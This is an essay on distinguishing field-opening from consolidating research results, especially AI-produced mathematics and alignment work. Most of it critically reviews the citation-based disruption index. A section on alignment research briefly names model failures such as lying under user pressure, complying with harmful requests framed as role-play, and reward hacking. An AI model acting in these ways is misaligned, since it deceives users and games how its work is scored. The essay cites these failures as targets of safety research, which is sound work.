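# Telling field-opening from gap-filling results in automated alignment research

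## What it means for a result to open a field or fill a gap

Broadly, a research result either fills a gap or opens a field. A gap-filling result, or *consolidating contribution*, extends, completes or confirms an existing line of work, so later work still relies on what came before it. A *field-opening contribution* gives other researchers new questions, methods or measures to work with, beyond the problem it solved. AI systems now produce many research results, especially in mathematics and increasingly in AI safety, and readers often cannot tell which kind a result is.

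In Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science*, Dashun Wang, who studies the workings of science at Northwestern University, argues that research needs people who ask questions as well as people who solve problems. His example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity and the LIGO experiment. Einstein's theory, completed in 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. It gave physicists new questions, including whether moving masses send out ripples in space. LIGO, a pair of very large detectors in the United States that nobody would have built without the theory, registered such ripples in 2015 and confirmed a prediction about a century old. Until then, physicists had only indirect evidence that the ripples exist.

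Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, distinguish work that suggests a scientific problem from work that solves one. As an example of the first, Per Bak and his co-authors proposed a model of self-organised criticality, in which a system such as a sandpile drifts on its own into a state where avalanches of every size occur. Streams of research followed. As an example of the second, Davis and colleagues cooled sodium atoms until they formed a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state in which the atoms behave as one quantum object, which theorists had long before suggested was possible. The two papers drew similar numbers of citations. Wu and colleagues also found that small teams more often set new directions, and that their successful research later becomes the basis for successes by large teams, which mostly develop existing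 directions.

Whether a result opens a field or fills a gap depends on the line of work it is compared with, and one result can do both. LIGO confirmed an old theory and also gave astronomers a new way to observe black holes. The sodium experiment also fits both labels. According to *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), it consolidated an earlier demonstration of condensation in rubidium while departing from several older techniques for trapping atoms. Most of the literature calls the field-opening side "disruption", which suggests that the other kind of work is second best. Russell Funk, one of the sociologists behind the standard measure of disruption, told Axios he would rather not use the word.

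### Correct, difficult, novel, important

When Quanta Magazine explained how it would cover AI and mathematics, its questions included how important mathematicians think a result is, how novel a connection between two branches is, and whether a problem was hard or only looked hard. These questions have separate answers, as does the more basic question of whether the result is correct. A result can do well on any of them without opening a field.

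Correctness is the easiest to separate, because software can now check it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports an AI agent that proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences. Such a conjecture is typically a guessed pattern in one sequence, and a proof settles whether that pattern holds. Some of the 44 proofs may also contain an idea worth reusing, but Lean's check doesn't show whether they do.

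The difficulty or size of a job is not evidence of whether its result opens a field or fills a gap. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how the startup Resolution had AI agents rewrite in Lean the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem about smoothing out the sharp points of geometric shapes. The agents worked for about a week from a 112-page plan, used an estimated $135,000 of computing and produced some 600,000 lines of code. Mathematicians had known the theorem for decades. The company already uses the resulting library to extend parts of a theory of how neural networks learn, so the work may still lead to something new, but the evidence for that would be the later use.

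Novelty is the property people most readily mistake for opening a field, and an AI system can produce it on request. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to correct bad behaviors in language models, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief. In a side experiment, they let an agent keep a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. For giving in to mistaken beliefs, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for ideas from experienced human researchers. Such a score compares a proposal with existing work, but no judge can tell with certainty from the text alone whether anyone will build on the proposal.

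Importance is the hardest property to separate from field-opening, because field-opening work is often important and people use the words interchangeably. But confirming or completing a great idea can also be worth a Nobel Prize. Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics for the sodium condensate, which extended someone else's discovery. Lin and colleagues computed the disruption index, a score based on how later papers cite a work, for 511 Nobel-winning papers, and 107 of them scored as consolidating. The index has its own problems, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

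Distinguishing these properties matters most when results arrive in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written work on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and 90 were on a list of the top 500 open problems as ranked by AI systems. These figures cover completeness, correctness and importance, but we can't calculate from them how many results gave mathematicians something new to work with.

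### Alignment research and what it means to automate it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophes from future advanced AI, such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. Much of the daily work concerns smaller failures in present systems. A model may make a false statement that contradicts its internal knowledge when a user pressures it. It may comply with a harmful request because someone framed it as role-play. It may also engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing what the user wanted.

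*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a given aim, for example to find out which training method best reduces deception. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure it, for example by deciding what would count as deception in a system much more capable than its overseers. Direct alignment work is the engineering of making a particular system better behaved.

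Automating any of this means handing it to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use the term "automated alignment researcher" for an agent that receives a research problem, proposes ideas, runs experiments, analyses the results, and shares its findings and code with other agents working in parallel. In their project, people still chose the problem and the scoring method.

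They also chose a problem that is *outcome-gradable*, meaning that a computer can score any proposed solution against a fixed measure, without anyone judging whether the method is elegant or plausible. The problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to teach it, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on true answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% from the teacher's flawed answers has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a PGR of 0.75.

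Other writers call these "number-go-up" tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists resistance to jailbreaks and the training of small models among its examples, and leaves people to decide which numbers are worth raising. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes ordinary experimental science as harder to evaluate than a number, though people have a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is even harder to evaluate, because often people can check it only by thinking it over.

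Outcome-gradable problems and consolidating results often go together, but solving a gradable problem can also open a field if the solution gives other researchers something to build on. A mathematical proof is about as gradable as research gets, yet its method may apply to a dozen other problems. In alignment, the weak-teacher problem illustrates both kinds of result. Collin Burns and colleagues set up the problem and its PGR measure in 2023, which gave others something to work on. A new training method that raises the PGR extends that line of work, at least until someone finds another use for the method. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between stages of automation. In the early stage it describes, agents optimise against measures that people have set. Only later do agents produce new research paradigms and measures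 of their own, and the paper gives PGR as an example of such a measure.

### Who needs the distinction

AI laboratories need to tell field-opening results from gap-filling ones to divide work between researchers and agents. Wen and colleagues want agents to take over well-specified problems so that researchers can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgement. That plan rests on a belief about which kind of result agents can deliver. If a laboratory mistakes agents' gap-filling results for field-opening ones, it might take its researchers off the vague problems too early, leaving nobody working on them. The opposite mistake is less harmful, since it mainly wastes researchers' time on problems that agents could have solved. Choosing research directions is also hard to hand over to agents. Bowkis and colleagues class it among the tasks that lack clear criteria and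 on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Funders face an older version of the problem. Funk told Axios that agencies often prefer research that confirms earlier work, because it is likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues studied papers from 2008 to 2012 whose authors acknowledged funding from large government agencies. Small teams usually do more of the field-opening work, but the small teams with this funding were indistinguishable from large ones in their tendency to develop existing ideas. The cause might be cautious reviewers, applicants who write for them, or the need to keep to a plan once it is funded. Funders who want new fields have to recognise promising early work, and the usual funding process may select against such work.

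Hiring and conference committees have less time than funders and, lately, far more to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice the number in each of the two previous years. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry about papers that solve important open problems but whose authors cannot say why the problem matters or what the natural next directions are. A field-opening result supplies those directions. If an author names none, some may still exist, but the committee has to find them. STOC now asks for a video in which an author explains the paper.

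Hiring also raises the question of who deserves the credit. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects authors to word their disclosures of AI help carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees use those disclosures to judge them. He points to a statement by theory faculty that would have committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. This limit removes the reward for volume but leaves open what a committee should look for in the three works. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants institutions to settle that now by naming the kinds of mathematical activity they wish to encourage, and then to reward those activities with jobs, publications and awards.

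The largest group is people who read that AI has made progress on alignment and take it as evidence that AI is becoming safer. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and notes that existing benchmarks quantify common failures. A better score on such a benchmark is evidence that a known failure has become rarer under known conditions, but it is weak evidence about failures that nobody has a way to measure yet. Creating those measures is field-opening work. Accumulating good scores does not solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that separate results can each be correct and still produce a badly overconfident safety assessment, because the experiments share assumptions and the agents that ran them share training data. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on how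 far safety research differs from other fields, raises the possibility that alignment depends more on conceptual breakthroughs than capabilities research does. If so, many gap-filling results could look like steady progress while the main obstacle remained.

### Four ways of judging, and two disputes

Researchers have tried four ways of telling field-opening results from gap-filling ones. The first is to check whether later papers cite a work alone or together with the earlier work it drew on. The second is to ask experts, through ratings, tiers or head-to-head comparisons, which results changed what their field can do. The third is to use the prizes a result wins, or the price someone will pay for it, as the measure. The fourth is to examine the result's methods and then track what other researchers do with them.

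People who favour different methods also disagree about what they are looking for, including whether *recombination*, the joining of known ideas that nobody had joined before, can count as opening a field. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who credited the model with combining existing things very well but did not see in the proof the spark of genius that mathematics sometimes shows. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* allows that recombining known techniques can amount to real research, and adds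 that it can be hard to judge how much of a solution was already in the literature.

The other dispute is whether anyone can see the difference when a result appears, or only years later. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of the Erdős result, mathematicians had solved other important problems with related techniques. But Wu and colleagues, who scored papers by how late their main burst of citations arrives, found that papers by one or two authors had an average delay score four times that of papers by teams of ten.

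## The case for reading it from citations

Researchers normally cite the results they use, so citations record how others used a work, but a simple count doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. Researchers who used the sandpile model mostly cited it without its predecessors, while those who used the sodium condensate nearly always cited Bose, Einstein and other predecessors as well. The *disruption index*, or CD index, scores this difference from −1, for the most consolidating work, to 1, for the most disruptive.

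### From patents to papers

Funk and Owen-Smith devised the index for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017). They wanted to settle an argument about whether company money pushes American universities towards improving what industry already has. Citation counts could not settle it, because company funding and public funding both led to highly cited patents. Using the index, they found that universities with deeper commercial ties tended to produce consolidating inventions, while those with more federal research money tended to produce inventions that drew attention away from their predecessors. Patents suited the method because US applicants must list relevant earlier inventions and have reasons to do it accurately. Leaving one out can invalidate a patent, and padding the list makes the patent harder to enforce.

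Authors of scientific papers face no such penalty. Wu, Wang and Evans still applied the index to 42 million journal articles, as well as patents and software projects, in their 2019 comparison of small and large teams, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. In the preprint, they report that even the result for patents depended on whose citations they counted. Disruption fell with team size when they counted the applicants' citations and rose when they counted those that patent examiners required. They kept the applicants' citations because, they argued, examiners point to competing inventions rather than ones the inventor built on.

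Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk then applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In 2023 they reported that the average paper had grown less disruptive since 1945 and the average patent since 1980. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, credit that study with starting a public debate about science policy.

### How the score works

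The *focal paper* is the one whose score we want. The calculation takes every later paper that cites the focal paper, or cites anything in its reference list, and puts it into one of three groups:

- n_i is the number of papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

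The index is then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Funk and Owen-Smith's original version gives the same result by averaging scores across later works. A later work scores 1 if it cites the focal work but no predecessor, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only predecessors.

If 60 later papers cite a focal paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.40. If the last number rises from 20 to 120, the focal paper still has 80 citations, but its score falls to 40/200, or 0.20, because more researchers have continued the older work without citing the focal paper.

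The same change raises a consolidating paper's score. If 20 papers cite it alone and 60 cite it together with its references, the score rises from −0.40 to −0.20. Leibel and Bornmann treat this as a flaw, since heavier use of the older work should make a paper look more consolidating, not less. In practice n_k is usually large, so most papers score very close to zero.

The usual illustration is a pair of celebrated papers, each cited more than a hundred times in its first five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Their double helix replaced earlier proposals, such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to keep citing them. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper scores −0.22. It used established theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons, and people who used the method kept citing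 the earlier work.

Those two scores use a five-year *citation window*, counting only papers from the first five years after publication. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) count all later papers in a different database and put Watson and Crick at 0.96. Some scores change much more. The score for Google's PageRank patent, which covers a way of ranking web pages, rose from 0.16 after five years to 0.37 by 2010.

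In their preprint, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between papers' five-year and fifty-year scores, so an early score is a fair guide across many papers, with plenty of exceptions. Lin and colleagues advise against the five-year window because a score can take ten years or more to settle, especially for disruptive work. By either standard, it is too early to use the index on a proof or an alignment result from 2026.

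### Comparing the scores with specialists' judgements

Funk and Owen-Smith had no panel of experts, so they looked first at patents whose history they knew. The patent on recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genes from one organism into another, scored 0.81. A Monsanto patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's weedkiller scored −0.85, and all 150 patents that cited it also cited its predecessors.

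Other cases fit less well. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, scored the maximum of 1.00, but it listed no earlier patents, so every patent that cited it had to count as citing it alone. An early Kodak patent on the digital camera scored only 0.06, although digital photography later displaced film. Funk and Owen-Smith suggest that no single patent covered that change. Their statistical checks mostly matched their expectations, but the relationships were weak. For example, they expected patents from universities and government laboratories to be more disruptive, and the correlation in each case was 0.02.

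Wu and colleagues interviewed 20 scholars, in fields from mathematics to psychology, and asked them to name papers that had disrupted their field and papers that had developed it. The 104 disruptive papers had an average score of 0.215, which is in the top 2% of all papers. The 86 developing papers averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. Lin and colleagues later reanalysed the answers and calculated an area under the curve of 0.83, which means that if we draw one paper at random from each list, the disruptive one has the higher score about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

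That is good agreement, and probably the best evidence that the index tracks what specialists mean by the words. But the panel had only twenty people, and the interviewers explained the two categories with the sandpile and condensate papers, which sat near opposite ends of the index. Scholars also tend to name famous, clear-cut cases when asked for examples. The survey is therefore weak evidence about ordinary or recent papers, which are the ones funders and hiring committees have to judge.

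Wu and colleagues also checked whole classes of papers. Review articles, which summarise other people's research, averaged −0.0009, and the original articles they reviewed averaged 0.0008. The difference of 0.0017 has the expected sign but is too small to help tell two papers apart. Words such as "introduce" and "change" were more common in the titles of disruptive papers, while "confirm" and "endorse" were more common in those of developing papers. A set of 877 Nobel-winning papers averaged 0.10, again in the top 2%.

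The Nobel comparison is weaker support than it looks, because consolidating papers, such as Kohn and Sham's, also win the prize. Later tests with Nobel papers have given conflicting results. Leibel and Bornmann describe one that compared 557 Nobel papers with others from the same journal issues and found nearly identical average scores, 0.236 for the Nobel papers and 0.239 for the rest. Another, which controlled for several other factors, found that the Nobel papers scored 0.071 higher.

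Tests against other expert choices are also mixed. Editors at *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, chose milestone papers from its history, and a sample of 39 scored about 0.15 higher on the index than comparable papers. For 21 milestones from a sister journal, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In both cases, the milestones stood out much more clearly by citation count than by the index, perhaps because the editors were choosing important papers of either kind.

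A larger test used 157,020 biology and medicine papers that specialists had tagged with reasons for recommending them. The index moved in the expected direction for five of eight tags, but in the opposite direction for "new finding".

Huang and Xie (2026) ran the most recent test in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, using six sets of acclaimed work that include Turing Award and Nobel papers. They compared the standard index with their own version, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results to avoid penalizing long reference lists. Their version separated the acclaimed papers from ordinary ones more sharply and more consistently. It still checks whether later authors cite a paper without its predecessors, so the result supports the basic idea but counts against using the standard index to judge single papers.

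### What 105 studies of a trend can support

Supporters of the index also point to how many studies have found the same decline. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies on the question and report that a large majority found that disruptiveness has fallen. They began with 1,587 works that cite at least one of four papers central to the method, searched for others by hand, and kept those with original evidence about change over time.

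The most useful studies on the list are those that don't use citations. An analysis of the wording of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Two others measured how closely products resemble one another, using 4,114 car models and 12,554 mobile devices. Another analyzed the sound of forró, a Brazilian dance music, and another analyzed 11,000 images of Japanese woodblock prints. All of them found a decline that changes in how people cite cannot explain.

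Two exceptions are fetal surgery, which has grown more disruptive, and AI research, which did so after 2014. The inventory presents such exceptions as evidence against a mechanical fault in the measure, on the grounds that a fault would be unlikely to produce such structured variation. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, since citing habits also differ between fields.

Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five authors. They openly add their own comments to some entries, and the entry for one study that found no trend includes two reasons to doubt it. The 105 tests are also not independent, because many use the same index or a close variant, and the inventory lists twenty that draw on a single database, Microsoft Academic Graph.

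Even if the decline is real, it would be little evidence that any one paper's score is accurate. An average over millions of papers can be accurate even if most of the individual scores are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The evidence from cars and woodblock prints makes a general decline more believable, but it doesn't test a citation score on a particular paper. That requires comparing the index with another judgement of the same paper, as the survey of 20 scholars did. The inventory excludes such validation studies unless they also contain evidence about a trend.

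### Two accounts of what a high score means

Lin and colleagues argue that people have misunderstood the index, including in their own group's earlier work. In their view, it measures whether a paper has displaced the most-cited work in its own reference list, rather than how innovative the paper is in itself.

They begin their argument by splitting the formula into two parts. The first, d, is (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j). It uses only papers that cite the focal paper, and it is positive if most of those papers don't cite its references. The second, R, is n_k/(n_i + n_j), which compares the papers that cite only the references with the papers that cite the focal paper. The index equals d/(1 + R). In the invented example, the change raises R from 0.25 to 1.5 but leaves d at 0.5, so the index falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

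R depends heavily on how often a paper's most-cited reference has been cited, because citations are very unequally distributed. In a sample of 1,000 papers, that one reference received on average 40% of all the citations to a paper's references. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median paper's top reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which is enough to shrink almost any score. Only about 1% of the papers had more citations than their top reference. Lin and colleagues drop a factor of about 2.5 in deriving their final formula, so the argument explains the rough size of scores better than their exact values.

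Lin and colleagues then look at which works the disruptive papers displaced. Watson and Crick's most-cited reference was Pauling and Robert Corey's rival structure for DNA. Of 49,077 highly cited and highly disruptive papers, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% if fields matched at random. They take this as a sign that disruptive papers give new answers to the questions their predecessors asked. But papers of every kind mostly cite their own field, so a comparison with consolidating papers would have been more informative.

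Displacement also seems too strong a word for some of their cases. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers scores 0.71, and its most-cited reference is Kurt Gödel's paper on incompleteness. Turing gave later researchers a model of computation that they could use without going back to Gödel, but he did not make Gödel's theorems obsolete.

If Lin and colleagues are right, a paper's score may not show whether it opened a new field. A paper may score high because it replaces the leading answer to an old question, without raising any new ones. A paper that asks a new question may have no rival to displace, and its score could stay low while researchers keep citing the well-known older works it drew on.

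Hongbo Fang and James Evans offer a different account in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025). Evans was also one of the three people who brought the index to scientific papers. He and Fang sort a focal paper's citations into three classes, based on what else each citing paper cites, and calculate the share in each class.

| Class of citation | What the citing paper also cites | Correlation of the share with the disruption index |
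|---|---|---|
| Foundation | More of the works that cite the focal paper than of the focal paper's references | 0.05 |
| Extension | More of the focal paper's references than of the works that cite it | −0.37 |
| Generalization | None of either | 0.37 |

Fang and Evans use the reference list of *Attention Is All You Need* as their example. This 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Long short-term memory, an older design for processing sequences, counts as a foundation because it is the work most cited by the others on the list. Dropout, a technique for training neural networks, has almost no citation links to the rest of the list. The paper uses it as a ready-made tool, which is what Fang and Evans mean by generalization.

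Correlations across 23 million papers suggest that a high disruption score goes with being a widely borrowed tool and is almost unrelated to being the foundation of a literature. Fang and Evans conclude that much of what people call disruption is generalization. That overstates the result a little, since a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores.

Fang and Evans see innovation moving from within fields to between them. The average share of generalization citations rose from 0.163 in 1991 to 0.360 in 2023, while foundation fell from 0.044 to 0.036 and extension from 0.793 to 0.604. In their inventory, Wu and colleagues count the paper as evidence of decline and describe generalization as falling too, but Fang and Evans report that it rose over the past three decades.

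The disagreement is about why a later author would cite a paper without its predecessors. Lin and colleagues think the paper has replaced them, while Fang and Evans think the later author often works in a distant field and was unlikely to come across them. Either kind of citation adds one to n_i. So does a citation to a standard piece of software, whether or not the software changed what the citing author chose to study. The formula cannot separate these cases, so someone has to read the citing papers to find out which one explains a high score.

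## The case that the index measures citing habits

A paper's score can also change for reasons unrelated to why anyone cited it. A database may have lost the paper's reference list, or authors in its field may now cite more works than they used to. Patterns that come from the data or the formula, rather than from what the index is meant to measure, are called *artefacts*. Critics argue that these are so large that the index mainly measures how researchers compile reference lists and how well databases store them.

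### Papers with no recorded references

If a focal paper has no references, no later paper can cite them. Then n_j and n_k are both zero, and the formula becomes

D = (n_i − 0) / (n_i + 0 + 0) = 1

The score is undefined without any citations, and one citation is enough for the highest possible score of 1.00. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction got its 1.00 this way.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that such records produced the decline that Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023. A bug in the plotting software had dropped every work with a score of exactly 1 from the 2023 study's histograms, although these works still counted towards its averages. Holst and colleagues found that the bug had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. The hidden papers were only 4.3% of the sample,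 which came from Web of Science, a commercial citation database, but at a score of 1 each they would add 0.043 to the average. Park and his co-authors reported an average of 0.040 for papers, so if both figures describe the same papers, the rest average roughly zero.

When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then looked up random samples of works that the databases listed without references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references in the original documents. The share of works listed without references fell over the decades, so they concluded that the decline in scores reflects improvements in the databases.

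Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied using the critics' own statistical model, which controls for works without references. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. For comparison, they put the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one at 0.131. When they used the critics' preferred database, SciSciNet, and left out papers without references, the average paper dropped 15.5 percentile points. That is about twice the change they calculated for international collaboration and a little over half the change for team size.

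They also criticized the quality of SciSciNet. About a fifth of the records in the critics' sample that they could match to another database were not research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, plus 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could explain why records without references became rarer. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had proper reference lists there. The 93% figure is therefore good evidence about SciSciNet but weak evidence about the database the 2023 study used.

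Holst and colleagues also tested Web of Science data, and the two sides still disagree about that test. Park and colleagues could not publish their paper-level records because of the database's licence, and they doubt that Holst and colleagues reconstructed those records properly. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) see the dispute as a reason for research about research to use open data.

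*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. According to VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, almost all of the decline disappears once they correct the errors, although the published title says only that artefacts "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, Park's business school, says a large decline remains. These statements conflict less than they seem to. In a sample of more than 20 million papers, even a very small fall is statistically significant, and a fall of 0.082 could look nearly flat beside the original curve. The same fall looks dramatic in percentiles because most scores are close together. Park and colleagues calculate that a rise of 0.082 would take a median paper to the 93rd percentile.

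Holst and colleagues randomly shuffled which papers cite which, while keeping each paper's date and its numbers of references and citations. The average score fell almost exactly as it did in the real data, so the fall didn't depend on which papers anyone had chosen to cite. Park and colleagues answer that shuffling preserves n_k, so the comparison needs a version of the index without it. With that version, the real scores fall and the shuffled ones stay flat. But the shuffled scores stay at about 1, the maximum, because random papers hardly ever cite both a focal paper and one of its references. Comparing the real scores with ones that stay near the maximum couldn't have revealed much, so this reply is less convincing than the regression.

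Some important papers have no references. Park and colleagues name the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, and argue that leaving out such work would distort any study of disruption. But an ordinary paper whose references are missing from the database gets the same score of 1, so the score can't show that Gabor's paper mattered. Many researchers now exclude papers with no recorded references. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), a comparison of countries, scores only papers that have both references and citations.

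### Longer reference lists

Researchers publish more papers than they used to and cite more works in each. The resulting growth in citations, called citation inflation, changes scores even if researchers' opinions of a paper stay the same.

The length of a paper's reference list can change its score even when later authors treat the paper in the same way. Suppose 100 later papers cite a focal paper, and each has a 5% chance of also citing any given one of its references. If the focal paper has 10 references, about 60 of the 100 will cite none of them. If it has 30, only about 21 will. Suppose also that each reference brings in another 20 papers that don't cite the focal paper. The score is then (60 − 40)/(100 + 200), or 0.07, with 10 references and (21 − 79)/(100 + 600), or −0.08, with 30.

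As n_k grows, it also pulls every score towards zero. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) conclude that the index is unsuitable for comparing different periods. They add that the bias also distorts comparisons with anything else that has changed over time, such as team size. When they adjusted for it, the decline no longer appeared throughout the whole period. The Economist reports that they found disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

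*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024), a preprint of their later work, states that their sample also came from SciSciNet. Park and colleagues' complaint therefore applies to them too, unless they filtered out the editorials and children's books. But the complaint doesn't affect the arithmetic, which would work the same way in a perfect database. A better reply is that other researchers have adjusted for inflation and still found a decline. Park and colleagues cite Yu and co-authors' analysis of 114 million papers from three databases, which dealt with both inflation and missing references.

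It is also unclear how much of the effect an analyst should remove. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a way of scoring researchers by their citations, had only six references and started a new line of research. People with unusual ideas may have little to cite, so a short list may be part of what makes a paper disruptive. If so, adjusting for list length removes some of what the index should detect, but not adjusting leaves the inflation in place. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, consider both options and find no clear reason to prefer either.

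### Papers with only a few citations

The index is a ratio, so a paper can score high with few citations. If two later papers cite a focal paper alone, one cites it along with one of its references, and no other paper cites those references, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, give this example and remark that no one would call such a paper a major breakthrough. Its score is well above 0.215, the average for the papers that scholars named as disruptive in Wu and colleagues' interviews. One more paper citing both the focal paper and one of its references would lower the score to zero.

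Funk and Owen-Smith foresaw part of this problem and offered a second index that multiplies the score by the number of citations. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) points out that this exaggerates tiny differences. Two papers with 10,000 citations each and scores of 0.002 and 0.001 get 20 and 10 respectively, although both are practically neutral. Requiring a minimum number of citations, or reporting citations and disruption separately, is simpler.

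### Two papers with one discovery

In November 1974, two teams of physicists announced that they had found the same particle, the J/psi. It didn't fit the accepted model, which had three kinds of quark, and the discovery changed particle physics so quickly that physicists call the change the November Revolution. Later authors naturally cited both teams' papers.

Suppose 100 later papers cite both discovery papers but nothing else that either discovery paper cites. If the two discovery papers don't cite each other, each has an n_i of 100 and an n_j of zero. If they do, each is one of the other's references, so all 100 later papers move from n_i to n_j. Leaving n_k aside, one added reference in each paper lowers its score from 1 to −1. The J/psi papers did cite each other, and this moved them from the top few per cent of scores to the bottom.

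*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) introduces a measure meant to avoid this. It uses an embedding, which represents items as points in an abstract space, with related items close together. From the pattern of citations, a neural network learns two points for each paper, one for the work it builds on and one for the work that builds on it. The embedding disruptiveness measure is the distance between the two points, which is large when the later literature has moved far from the earlier literature. One extra reference hardly moves either point, so both J/psi papers get high scores.

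The physicists' case isn't unique. Disruption scores for 302 Nobel-winning papers and 278 milestone papers form two separate clusters, mainly because of simultaneous discoveries, according to the study. Other examples include reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and asymptotic freedom, a property of the force between quarks. The new measure recovers these cases, but it is harder to explain. Anyone can list and check the papers that produced a score on the original index, but the new measure is a distance between two learned points and doesn't come with such a list.

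### Repairs to the formula

Researchers have proposed many less drastic changes. Most of these variants can be combined, so Leibel and Bornmann can only give examples of the possibilities in their review.

| Variant | Change to the index | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DI5 | A paper counts towards n_j only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references | Routine citations of one or two famous works |
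| Exclusion of top references | The calculation leaves out the most-cited few per cent of references | One famous reference dominating the score |
| No n_k | The calculation leaves out papers that cite only the references | The size of the older literature |
| Separate scores | Disruption is n_i, and consolidation is n_j, each divided by the total | Work that does both |

The repairs give different results in the J/psi example. Under DI5, the 100 later papers no longer count towards n_j, since each cites only one of the references. They don't count towards n_i either, so the focal paper's score doesn't rise above zero. If we instead exclude the most-cited reference, which is probably the other discovery paper, all 100 count towards n_i again and the score returns to 1. Leaving out n_k wouldn't help.

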